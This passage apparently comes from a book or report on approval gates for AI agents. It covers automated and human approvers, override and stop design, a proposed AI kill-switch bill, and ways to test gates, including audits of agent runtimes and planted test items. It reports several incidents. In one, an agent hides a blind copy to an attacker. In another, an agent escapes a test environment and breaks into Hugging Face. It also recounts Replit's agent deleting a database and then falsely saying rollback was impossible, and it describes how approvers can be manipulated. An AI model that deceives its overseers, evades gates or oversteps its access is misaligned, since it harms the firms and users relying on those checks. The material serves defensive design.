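The testers caught 15% of the commands that the automated approver blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands it missed were also harder for people to catch. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the approver's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, and the two together would have caught 90.5%. Either way, adding human review would have raised the catch rate by less than two percentage points and required someone to read every request.

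The result depends heavily on the reviewer. If m is the share of dangerous requests that the automated approver misses, and p is the share of those misses that a person catches, the two together block

1 − m(1 − p)

With m at 11% and p at 5%, this comes to 89.6%. A reviewer who caught a hypothetical 80% of the misses would raise it to 97.8%.

Some reviewers could plausibly do much better than the testers, who had no stake in the project. Anthropic also chose commands that were clearly dangerous as written, which suits a model that judges text. The furniture firm's finance manager can phone the timber merchant about the new account number and learn things a model couldn't learn from reading the tool call.

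The value of a catch also depends on the loss it prevents. Six more catches in 1,053 hardly justify reading every command in a disposable project, but they easily justify it if each caught command would have wiped a customer database.

### Fifteen models as approvers

The information given to an automated approver can matter more than the choice of model. Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 current models from nine companies to judge 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them. Each model judged every request twice, once from the agent's description and once from the trusted card, which the gate builds from the tool call itself.

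In one request, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss. The agent added a blind copy to an attacker's address and left this out of its description. All 15 models approved the email when judging from the description but refused it when judging from the card. Overall, they caught 30% of the harmful requests from descriptions and 98% from cards. The lowest rate for any model using cards was 90%, well above the highest rate using descriptions, 52%.

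The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when given the card, compared with none when given the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test material. To avoid using real documents, the researchers had filled some messages with text such as "report placeholder". Only the card showed this text, so the models rejected those requests for sending a placeholder instead of the report. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

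Models that had the card made almost the same decisions with or without the agent's explanation. Anthropic, by contrast, found that auto mode handled overstepping worse when its approver could also read the agent's messages and tool results. The difference may be due to length, since those transcripts are much longer than a card. The 98% comes from a small set of handmade requests, and no attacker was adapting to the models' answers, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

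### Which decisions to hand over

The arguments for an automated approver are that it is faster than a person and that its attention does not fade during a long session. In the tests of Caper, the approver typically took about three seconds, while volunteers using the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study took 33 seconds. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

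Without a second model to approve actions, many users would turn off permission checks rather than review each action carefully. Anthropic calls a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for these users, but "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully.

The approver may share the agent's blind spots. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex each used an approver from the same company as the agent, and Qwen Code used the same model for both jobs. OpenAI argues that separating the jobs helps because the agent is under pressure to finish its task and the approver is not. That argument addresses the pressure, but not gaps in knowledge or errors from training that both models share. No experiment described here measures how much a shared origin matters. A firm worried about this could use an approver from another company.

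Manipulation is a more serious problem because an attacker can practice on the model, which a fraudster cannot do with the finance manager. Anyone can install Claude Code or Codex and try different wordings until one gets past the approver, and that wording will probably work against many other users. Withholding tool results from the approver blocks the easiest way to manipulate it, but others remain. For example, auto mode's approver reads the project's standing instructions, so someone who can edit them may be able to influence its decisions.

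A model also cannot take responsibility. An employer can't discipline it and a court can't hold it liable, so the blame for a bad approval falls on the people who chose to rely on it. A cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." Even an accurate model can't meet a legal requirement for a person, so it can't be one of the two people who must confirm a biometric match under the EU's AI Act, or provide the human intervention that the GDPR lets people demand.

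A gate should therefore record when an approval came from a model, and never accept that approval where a rule requires a person's. In Claude Code, for example, if an organization has marked a connected service as needing a person's approval, requests to use it generally skip the automated approver and go straight to the user.

Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions that make high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The Gusto engineer switches out of auto mode when an agent is working on live systems and checks each tool call by hand. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

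At the furniture firm, an automated approver would be most useful for the 900 routine actions a day that nobody has time to read, because it would take no decision away from a person. If it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, the rate on Anthropic's own traffic, it would hold up about four a day. The timber payment should still go to the finance manager. The clerk had asked the agent to deal with the week's invoices, including this one, so an automated approver might well let it through.

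## When an override is permitted and what happens when nobody answers

Even with good rules and careful approvers, a gate will sometimes block a payment that the firm urgently needs to make, or allow something harmful. The firm therefore needs one override to release what the gate has blocked and another to stop what it has allowed. It also has to decide what the gate does when nobody answers a request for a decision.

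### Why stopping and releasing need opposite designs

Giving more people the power to stop an action makes the firm safer, while giving more people the power to release one does the opposite. Suppose ten employees can see the agent's pending payments, and each has a 10% chance of noticing a bad one. If any of them can stop it, the chance that someone does is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Now suppose that any of the ten can release a blocked payment, and that each has a 1% chance per year of losing a device to a thief or believing a fraudster. The chance that at least one of them does so is

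1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

With only one such person, it would be 1%. The numbers are invented, and both calculations assume that the employees' mistakes are unrelated.

If anyone can stop an action, someone may do so over a false alarm or out of spite, as when an angry employee halts the payroll. The gate should therefore record who stopped the action, but request the reason afterward. Restarting should require the same approval as a release, since otherwise one careless click could undo the stop. In Claude Code, a single approval restarts auto mode after repeated blocks, which may be acceptable for a coding tool but not for an agent that can pay suppliers.

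Article 14(4) of the EU's AI Act distinguishes stopping one output from stopping the whole system. In the European Commission's text, point (d) lets overseers decline to use the system "in any particular situation", or "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Point (e) lets them intervene in its operation or bring it "to a halt in a safe state".

If a system ranks job applicants, a recruiter can disregard a score, override it by putting someone else first, or reverse it by reinstating an applicant the system has already rejected. In a system that makes payments, the power to reverse is of little use once the money has left the bank.

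A safe state matters for agents because a sudden stop can do damage. If someone stops the furniture firm's agent when it has moved 1,400 of 3,000 supplier records to a new system, the firm is left with two incomplete sets of records. A better stop procedure, which Summer Yue did not have, would finish or undo the current step, start nothing new and note where the work ended.

Points (d) and (e) do not require a second person or set a time limit. This works well when a person is stopping something, but less well when the system's output is itself a refusal. An employee who overrides the rejection of a loan application releases money, so a bank would want to add its own conditions.

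### Conditions for releasing a blocked output

An ordinary approval answers a question the gate has asked. An override to release contradicts an answer the gate has already given, so the person who makes it should know something the safeguard did not. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a computing lecture about agents, calls this a break-glass path, like a fire alarm behind a pane of glass. The lecture requires it to have "stronger identity, logging, and after-review". For a payment, a fuller set of conditions would be:

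- A named reason: the requester states which rule blocked the action and what fact the rule did not take into account. Urgency alone is not enough, because fraudsters also say their requests are urgent.
- Stronger proof of identity: a thief with the manager's phone may be able to give ordinary approvals, so an override should require a different device, such as a hardware wallet in the office safe.
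- A second person: this person must be as independent of the requester as any other approver.
- A narrow scope: the override releases one exact action and leaves the rule in force for everything else.
- An expiry: ordinary approvals in the lecture last 15 minutes and work once, and an override should not last longer.
- A later review: someone who neither requested nor approved the release examines it soon afterward.

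The lecture's table lists "two-person or break-glass" as the control for irreversible actions, which suggests that one person could use the emergency override alone. That is hard to accept for a large bank transfer, because a later review cannot bring the money back. A firm could reasonably let one person release something it can undo, or a payment below a low cap.

### An emergency release from request to review

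Suppose the timber merchant really has changed banks. The gate blocks payments to any account added to the supplier file in the past three days. On Friday afternoon, the merchant's driver refuses to unload until the firm pays the overdue €18,400, and without the timber the workshop will be idle on Monday.

1. At 4:05, the buyer requests an emergency release. The request names the three-day rule, explains that the merchant changed banks on Wednesday, and estimates the cost of a lost day's production.
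2. At 4:12, the finance manager calls the merchant on the number in last year's contract. The bookkeeper reads out the new account number, which matches the held payment. The manager takes the hardware wallet from the safe, reads the payee, account and amount on its screen, and signs.
3. At 4:20, the owner calls the merchant's director, whom he has known for years, and hears the same account number. He signs on his own device.
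4. At 4:21, the gate verifies both signatures and checks that they are unused and less than 15 minutes old. It also checks that the invoice is still unpaid and that nobody has edited the supplier file since the request. It then sends the payment.
5. The gate stores a receipt with the reason, both signatures, and the bank's own record of the amount and account.
6. On Monday, the firm's outside accountant reviews the release and confirms with the merchant that the money arrived.

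A fraudster could tell the same story, so both callers use contact details that the firm already had. The repeated check at 4:21 follows the lecture's advice to confirm, just before acting, that the facts behind an approval still hold. If the buyer had paid the invoice by card at 4:15, both signatures would still be valid, and without this check the firm would pay twice.

The receipt uses the bank's record because the agent's account of what it did may be wrong. According to the lecture, Replit's agent deleted the production database and then told its user that a rollback was impossible, but the restore worked.

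The accountant should also look for patterns in the overrides. If staff have overridden the three-day rule eight times in a quarter, always for genuine changes of bank, the rule may be too strict. If the same buyer made all eight requests, those requests deserve a closer look even if every payment was genuine.

### What nobody may release inside the system

Some actions may be too dangerous to release even with these conditions. Auto mode in Claude Code has hard denies, which are actions Anthropic designed the automated approver never to approve. They include sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user can lift many ordinary blocks by naming the action precisely, but this does not lift a hard deny. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organizations can add their own hard denies.

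In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after the report's upload to an internal drive failed. Auto mode blocked the leak and asked the user what to do next.

A hard deny arguably only moves the decision to the user. Users can change modes with one keyboard shortcut, and by June 2026, 62% had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. In manual mode, the same request goes to a person, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Users who run the command themselves may paste what the agent wrote without reading it.

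A hard deny does restrict the agent, however. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from reading permission into something the user had said. That mistake should not release an action in a category where the user's permission does not count. An agent working overnight also cannot get past the block by rewording its request, as long as it cannot change its own mode. The approver still has to recognize the leak, so a well-disguised one may get through.

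A hard deny therefore effectively limits what the agent can do alone, but only weakly limits what its user can do. A firm that wants the limit to bind users too has to enforce it outside Claude Code, for example by blocking uploads to unknown addresses on its network. The furniture firm could protect its accounting backups in the same way. The gate would refuse every request to delete them, and the agent would have no credentials for the backup service. Anyone with a good reason to delete a backup would have to sign in to that service directly.

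### Vetted access to outputs that are blocked for others

A security researcher may need hundreds of answers that a model refuses to give the public, such as how an attacker could exploit a newly discovered flaw. Going through an emergency procedure for each answer would be impractical. OpenAI instead vets the user once, then provides a model that refuses fewer requests.

*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes OpenAI's program, which started in February 2026, as a framework based on identity and trust. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, OpenAI later expanded it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The expansion came with a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests for legitimate security work and can analyze compiled software for malware without its source code.

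Business customers and security professionals can apply to OpenAI by describing their organization and intended use and showing government-issued identification. OpenAI decides whom to admit and may suspend anyone at its sole discretion. Its terms limit access to defensive and authorized work, and to the accounts, keys and users it has approved. A separate tier covers approved government missions and excludes general corporate security.

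Since June 1, 2026, OpenAI has also required individuals with access to its most permissive models to turn on its strictest account protection, which relies on passkeys or security keys. Organizations can instead attest that their own sign-in system resists phishing. Customers may not pass the access on to outside users or build it into products. OpenAI still blocks some requests from vetted users, including requests for credential theft, malware deployment and the exploitation of other people's systems.

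It is less clear what OpenAI logs, because the terms for participants do not mention it. The website Botcrawl reports that OpenAI may limit permissive models where it cannot see how they are used, for example when a customer has arranged for OpenAI not to retain data. This suggests that OpenAI wants records it can review, but it does not show what those records contain or how long OpenAI keeps them.

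OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities more cautiously. It rates the model Critical, meaning the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and devise ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Fortune (2026), only a small group had full access at first, including the US government and companies in the trusted access program. OpenAI declined to name the companies.

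OpenAI has a similar arrangement for GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research. *Request access* states that a member of OpenAI's team reviews each application, and that applicants must be organizations engaged in legitimate scientific research. That page dates from the model's research preview. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* announced on September 11, 2026 that the preview was ending and that eligible organizations worldwide could now get access. The program controls who can use the model, and does not release individual blocked answers.

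Vetted access meets only some of the conditions for an emergency release. The user states a purpose and proves their identity, but no second person approves individual answers, and the cyber program's terms set no expiry date. Vetted access resembles a standing rule, so anyone who steals a vetted account, or hijacks a vetted user's agent with planted text, also gets the permissive model. The terms make the customer responsible for everything done with its credentials and require it to cover claims against OpenAI that result from misuse. This liability gives customers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't undo the help an attacker has already received.

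Even so, judging the user seems more sensible here than judging each answer. A defender and an attacker may ask the same question about the same flaw, so a reviewer who saw only the answer could rarely tell which of them had asked. Reviewers would also tire from handling thousands of users' requests.

### When nobody answers

Suppose the gate sends the finance manager a request to approve the timber payment at 3 p.m. on Friday and receives no reply by 5. The gate can proceed in four ways.

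| Response to silence | What happens to the payment | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | It waits until she answers | She may approve it after the facts have changed |
| Cancel | The agent has to request it again | The firm may miss a deadline |
| Escalate | The request goes to her deputy | A fraudster can wait for the less careful approver to be on duty |
| Proceed | The bank sends the money | Anyone who can keep her from answering can release a payment |

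A gate that fails closed holds the output whenever the gate breaks or nobody answers. The UT Austin lecture states the rule: "Never convert 'operator unavailable' into implied permission." If the gate released outputs after a time limit, a hostile agent that can block messages could release a payment without forging an approval, by keeping the request from reaching the manager's phone.

The safer responses work well together. The gate could hold the payment for an hour, then escalate it to a deputy who is equally entitled to approve it, and cancel the request at the end of the day. The lecture recommends that a blocked action leave a short summary giving the reason for the block, the current state, and a proposed next step that the agent has prepared but not carried out. The manager could then decide quickly on Monday without reconstructing what happened.

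Failing closed can itself do harm when waiting is costly. Let p be the chance that an unanswered request is bad, L the loss if a bad action goes ahead, and D the loss if a good one has to wait. Proceeding costs pL on average, and holding costs (1 − p)D, so proceeding is cheaper only if

p < D / (D + L)

If delaying the timber payment would cost €500 and a fraudulent payment would cost €18,400, the gate should hold the payment unless the chance of fraud is below 2.6%. This chance is hard to estimate, and it will be higher among unanswered requests if attackers can prevent approvers from answering.

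For a defensive action, the calculation can instead favor acting without approval. Suppose that at 2:40 a.m. a security agent detects what looks like ransomware encrypting the firm's files and asks to disconnect the file server, but the person on call is asleep. If the attack is real, waiting until morning could cost €200,000, while disconnecting a healthy server overnight might cost €3,000. On these invented figures, the agent should disconnect the server unless the alarm is more than 98.5% likely to be false.

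The firm can allow this without treating silence as consent. Disconnecting the server is a stop that the firm can reverse in the morning, so the owner can authorize it in advance. The authorization should cover only the disconnection, not deleting the infected files or attacking the intruder's computer, because a mistake in either could be permanent. An attacker could still trigger a false alarm to take the server offline, so the agent should also wake several people.

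Urgent medical decisions are harder, because acting and waiting can both cause permanent harm. Suppose a hospital's agent reads a blood test showing dangerously high potassium, which can stop the heart, and drafts an order for treatment while the doctor on duty is in surgery. Holding the order could kill the patient, but so could giving the wrong drug because the laboratory mixed up two samples. The gate should hold the order but send the test result at once to the nurse and a second doctor. If neither doctor can respond, the nurse can follow an emergency protocol that doctors approved beforehand. The time limit for escalation should be minutes, compared with an hour for the timber payment.

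### A government order to stop

On July 23, 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the federal government stop an AI system. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that the agent had escaped from a test environment and was trying to complete its task.

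The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in the text its sponsor published, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful systems. It covers systems that required more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The Secretary would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as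 practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify its compliance. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would count as refused and the system would stay stopped, just as a payment stays held when nobody answers at a gate that fails closed. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

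A mistaken order at this scale could cut off hospitals, banks and millions of other users, so a stop cannot be as easy or as widely available as at a furniture firm. It makes sense to give the power to one senior official and attach conditions. The bill also directs the department to consider milder measures when it writes the rules, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

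The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others, whereas the break-in began in a test of an unreleased model. The testing exclusion might not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming, one form of such testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agent had left its environment. But an unreleased model seems unlikely to meet the bill's revenue threshold. DW adds that the government would still depend on private companies to carry out its orders, and that future models may be able to bypass a kill switch.

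John Kennedy's separate Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would also require a kill switch but let the companies decide when to use it. On September 16, 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) quotes Paul asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". The House bill's thresholds would exclude most medical software, but a program built on a covered model could still stop working if the government shut down that model.

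As of late November 2026, the House bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress begins in January. Otherwise, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

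## Testing whether the gate works

The furniture firm has to test its gate by trying to get a payment past it, because a diagram cannot show whether the gate will hold. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes a mechanical gate, which blocks an action until a condition such as a valid signature is met, from an attentional gate, which shows a person evidence and requires a decision. The firm's gate is both, so testers have to find out whether the software can be made to release a payment without approval and whether the finance manager notices a bad request.

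### Following one payment through the gate

Jarmak recommends tracing one action from approval to its lasting effect, then making the gate fail on purpose. This belongs in an isolated copy of the system, because a failed test releases whatever the gate was holding. The firm could connect the copy to a practice account at the bank and take these steps in order:

1. Follow an approved payment. The agent requests €6,000 for a test supplier, and the manager approves it. The tester compares the payee, account and amount in the tool call, the stored copy, the card, the signed message and the bank's record. They should all match, and the bank should show one payment.
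2. Reject a payment. The agent then tries again with the same request identifier, through a second agent, and by any other route to the bank that it can find.
3. Let a request time out. The tester waits until the deadline has passed, then sends a late approval.
4. Edit a payment. The tester changes the amount after the manager has approved it. The gate should refuse the changed payment until she approves a new card.
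5. Reuse an old approval. The tester submits it again for the same payment, for a different one, and after restoring the gate's data from a backup made before the approval was used.
6. Switch off part of the gate. The tester stops the policy check, the signature check, the database and the connection to the manager's phone, one at a time, and removes any program the gate depends on.

After each of steps 2 to 6, the tester should check that the bank's record shows no new payment, because the gate might report a refusal after the money has left. Step 1 is needed because a gate that never released anything would pass all the other steps.

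Two of Jarmak's own controls failed in this way. One was a queue meant to reserve certain decisions for a person. Scripts could bypass it when components were missing, and the software did not properly check that the command it ran was the one the person had reviewed. The other control required a coding agent to reproduce a fault before changing any code, but it stopped enforcing that rule when a program it needed was missing. These cases don't show how often gates fail. But a routine update can remove a program the gate needs, so the firm should repeat step 6 after every update.

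### Whether the approver controls the outcome

Jarmak also lists four conditions for an effective human gate, taken from a 2024 framework by Sterz and colleagues:

- Causal power: the approver can stop or change this exact action.
- Epistemic access: the approver can get the evidence needed to judge the action before it takes effect.
- Self-control: the approver can decide freely, without a forced default or an impossible workload.
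- Fitting intentions: the approver intends to check for the risk in question and is prepared to do so.

The rejection test covers causal power if the manager runs it from her ordinary account, since a demonstration by an administrator wouldn't show what she can do. To test epistemic access, the tester can ask her where a held payment will go and how the firm could get the money back, before showing her the answers. The rate of requests gives some evidence about self-control, since 100 an hour leave her 36 seconds for each.

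An interview can reveal a problem with intentions. If the manager believes she is confirming that the timber arrived, and the buyer believes the same, nobody is checking the account number. Sterz and colleagues did not validate their framework with experiments, so its conditions help find faults but can't show that a gate without these faults will catch bad requests.

### An audit of ten agent runtimes

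Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software packages, or runtimes, in October 2026 and found that they usually left the approval step within the agent's reach. The researchers could also measure binding, one of their seven properties of an approval, in eight approval mechanisms. They tried to change an approved action in each mechanism in two ways: through the documented command that resumes a paused agent, and by editing the agent's saved data. Three mechanisms passed, four failed, and one partly passed because it resisted only the first method.

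| Approval mechanism | Could the action change after approval? | Could a rollback let one approval work twice? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | No | Yes |
| AutoGen, approval of code | No | No |
| Model Context Protocol, Python version | No | Not applicable |
| Google ADK | Only by editing saved data | Yes |
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes |
| Agno | Yes | Yes |
| Pydantic AI | Yes | Yes |
| CrewAI, check before each tool call | Yes, by code that runs after the check | No |

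The last column corresponds to the backup test in step 5. Five mechanisms kept the record of a used approval only in the agent's saved state. Restoring an earlier state erased that record, and the action ran again. A crash followed by an ordinary recovery could have the same effect without an attacker.

The researchers could measure flooding in seven runtimes, and none of the seven limited approval requests. In five of them, a single turn by the model produced 20 pending approvals. The runtimes stored approvals as unsigned flags, and by the researchers' reading, none produced a signed record that an outsider could verify.

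Results can change between versions. An earlier report found that attackers could replace an approved action in Agno up to version 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues reproduced the problem in 3.0.10 and in 3.1.3, the latest version they tested. Version 3.1.3 stopped a simple repeat of an approved call, but not a repeat after a rollback.

The audit left out some of the most widely used products. The researchers wrote test procedures for Claude Code, the command-line version of Codex, and Cursor, but did not run them. They read OpenClaw's code without running it, and they excluded 32 results from their counts because these rested on judgment. They tested each runtime's documented approval feature, which a careful developer can strengthen. The four failures are therefore a reason to test a gate built on those packages, but they can't be used to estimate how many gates in use are broken.

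### Planting bad requests

A gate can pass every software test and still release a fraudulent payment if the manager approves it. The firm can measure how often she would catch one by planting known bad requests in her queue. Mitchell and colleagues call these requests canaries and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

Suppose she catches all n planted items. If her true catch rate were c, the chance of this would be cⁿ. The lowest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which that chance is 5%:

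c = 0.05^(1/n)

With 20 items, c is 0.861, so catching all 20 shows that her true rate is above 86%. With 60, it is above 95%. Turning the formula around gives the number needed to show a chosen rate without a miss:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(c)

A single miss lowers the result considerably, especially in a short test.

| Planted items caught | True catch rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | Above 86% |
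| 19 of 20 | Above 78% |
| 60 of 60 | Above 95% |
| 59 of 60 | Above 92% |
| 299 of 299 | Above 99% |

The firm can identify a poor approver with far fewer items. If she misses all of the first five, it can conclude with the same confidence that her true catch rate is below 45%, without waiting for the other 55.

If the manager sees 100 requests a day and three of them are planted, she will see 60 planted requests in four weeks. With 20 requests a day and the same share planted, reaching 60 would take five months. The firm can shorten the test by planting a larger share, but she may then become more careful because bad requests are no longer rare. In that case, the test would overstate how well she does in a normal week.

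The calculation also depends on the planted items resembling the real dangers. If the 60 items are divided equally among changed account numbers, duplicate invoices and extra email recipients, a perfect score shows only that she catches more than 86% of each kind. Catching 60 obvious frauds would be weak evidence that she can catch a subtle one. The firm should also plant some unusual but legitimate requests, since otherwise she could get a perfect score by refusing everything strange.

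There is some disagreement about whether to plant errors in live work. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, describes a "forced error" mode in its non-binding guide to human oversight under the EU's AI Act. In its example, a system proposes the wrong dose for an insulin pump, and the doctor has to notice and correct it. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one.

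That caution makes sense for insulin. For payments, the firm can plant test items in the live queue if the gate blocks them even after approval. As a backup, each item could name an account that the bank will reject. The firm should tell the manager that an item was planted as soon as she decides on it, so that she doesn't phone a merchant about a fraud that never happened. A separate test environment is safer but less informative, because people who know they are being tested may read more carefully.

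### Planted images in airport security

Airports have the longest record of testing people in this way, but the idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitoring and industrial inspection. Malone, Berkowitz and Felbinger later planned a trial for the US Federal Aviation Administration at Los Angeles International Airport, of a system that projected images of threats for training and testing.

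In the modern version, known as threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image, so the test does not replace the real inspection.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system planted an image in 2.9% of bags, within the 1% to 4% range that airports generally use. The researchers wanted to know whether the screeners' scores reflected real differences between them and predicted performance on real threats.

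Testing each screener on about 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, which means 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and 30% from chance. This held only if the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than 10% on average. When nearly everyone scores close to 100%, the scores can't separate good screeners from very good ones.

The researchers cite advice that reliability should be at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual. They found that reliability grew with the number of images as a standard formula predicts:

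r₂ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test, and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. A score with a reliability of 0.7 on 100 images would need about 170 images to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9. Sixty planted payments could therefore show that the finance manager is above a chosen minimum, but a firm should not use them to rank her against her deputy.

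The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on planted images also did better on these tests. This is the best evidence that planted items measure something useful, though it comes from a single airport. An earlier study by other researchers found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

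Screeners can sometimes recognize a planted image because it looks wrong. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. They judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected onto bags. A planted invoice from "Test Supplier Ltd" would have the same weakness. The firm could instead change one detail in real invoices, as a fraudster would.

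Screeners at that airport caught 88% of planted images, and other studies found rates of about 80% to 90%. Anthropic's coding testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and some of the images were probably easy. But the screeners were trained for one kind of search, knew that planted images were coming, and got feedback each time they pressed the button. EU rules also require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. When an organization designs the job around checking, people can evidently do it much better than they did in Anthropic's experiment.

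Planted items can also show when performance falls. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research center, describes a study in which screeners' hit rate began to drop after ten minutes when their workload was high. The hit rate fell by only 2% at first, then declined faster. A firm would need many planted items to detect the initial drop. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend combining data over time and using a large collection of items that represents what screeners should find.

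### Approval rate, decision time and override rate

Most gates already record how often people approve and how long they take. Collecting these figures takes less work than testing with planted items, but the figures are harder to interpret.

A high approval rate, such as Claude Code's 97%, doesn't by itself show whether anyone is reading the requests. Jarmak discusses a practitioner's proposal to give an agent more authority once people approve about 95% of its actions unchanged, and notes that no measurement supports the 95% threshold. Under this rule, the agents with the least careful approvers would be the first to act alone.

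The approval rate is more useful if the firm calculates it separately for each kind of action and counts corrections. In one of Jarmak's examples, a reviewer approves every database query, but only after fixing its date range or the customer it applies to. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would get every query wrong alone. The total must also include requests that people refused or never answered, because leaving them out makes the agent look better than it is.

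Decision time can show that someone did not read a request, since nobody can check a 600-word email in three seconds. A long decision proves much less, because the manager may have left the card open while away. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for patterns, such as decisions that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the request is more complicated. They also propose recording whether the approver looks for more evidence when the stakes rise. For a large payment, the gate could record whether the manager opened the supplier file.

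The override rate is the share of the agent's proposals that the manager refuses or changes. If it falls from 5% to 1%, the agent may have improved, or the manager may have stopped checking carefully. Deliberately planted bad proposals can help separate these explanations. If she still catches nine out of ten, the agent has probably improved, but if she now catches only five, she is missing errors that the firm couldn't detect from the approval record alone. The firm can also track payments it later has to reverse, although some frauds take months to discover.

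All these measures become less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate them. A manager judged on decision time can leave each card open for a minute without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer may later use the data to evaluate staff. Some airports already reward or penalize screeners for their scores. The firm should decide before it starts who will see the manager's results and what they may do with them.

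### What an outside assessor needs

An insurer, auditor or regulator can't judge a gate from a list of approvals. For each request, the assessor needs a record of:

- the exact action, in the form the gate stored, and its digest;
- the card the approver saw;
- who gave the agent the task, who decided, and which enrolled device signed;
- the times of the request, the decision and the action;
- the decision, including refusals, corrections and requests that nobody answered;
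- the rule that held the action, and the versions of the model and the gate;
- the result, according to the bank or other service that carried it out.

AESIA likewise advises recording what the system proposed and what the responsible person finally did. Planted items need a label in the record, or they will distort the approval rate.

The approver's signature lets the assessor check an approval without trusting the firm's database. ASU, the gate built by Kodathala and colleagues, also keeps a log in which each entry depends on the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. A secret key prevents outsiders from rebuilding the chain, but a firm that holds the key could still rebuild it. If the firm sent the assessor the log's latest digest every month, the assessor could detect any later change to the entries that digest covers.

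Even a perfect log contains only the actions that reached the gate, so the assessor should also pick payments above €5,000 from the bank statement and look for the approval for each one. A payment with no approval means something bypassed the gate. The assessor also needs the dated results of the failure tests and the planted items, including the failures.

### Who has to prove that oversight works

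*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) compared 41 policies with research on how people work with algorithms. Some policies restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed officials' discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that they often make decisions worse when they override an algorithm. The policies therefore create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for a faulty system by blaming the person who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

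Green would first require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to support its plan for human oversight with evidence that the oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

The review covers government algorithms, many of which give advice about people's futures, where the right answer may not be known for years. Jarmak argues that the review's negative conclusion extends only to reviewers who have no good way to check an output. A programmer can run tests on code, and a finance manager can compare an account number with the supplier file. That is a good reason to expect better results from them, but the firm still has to measure whether they do these checks.

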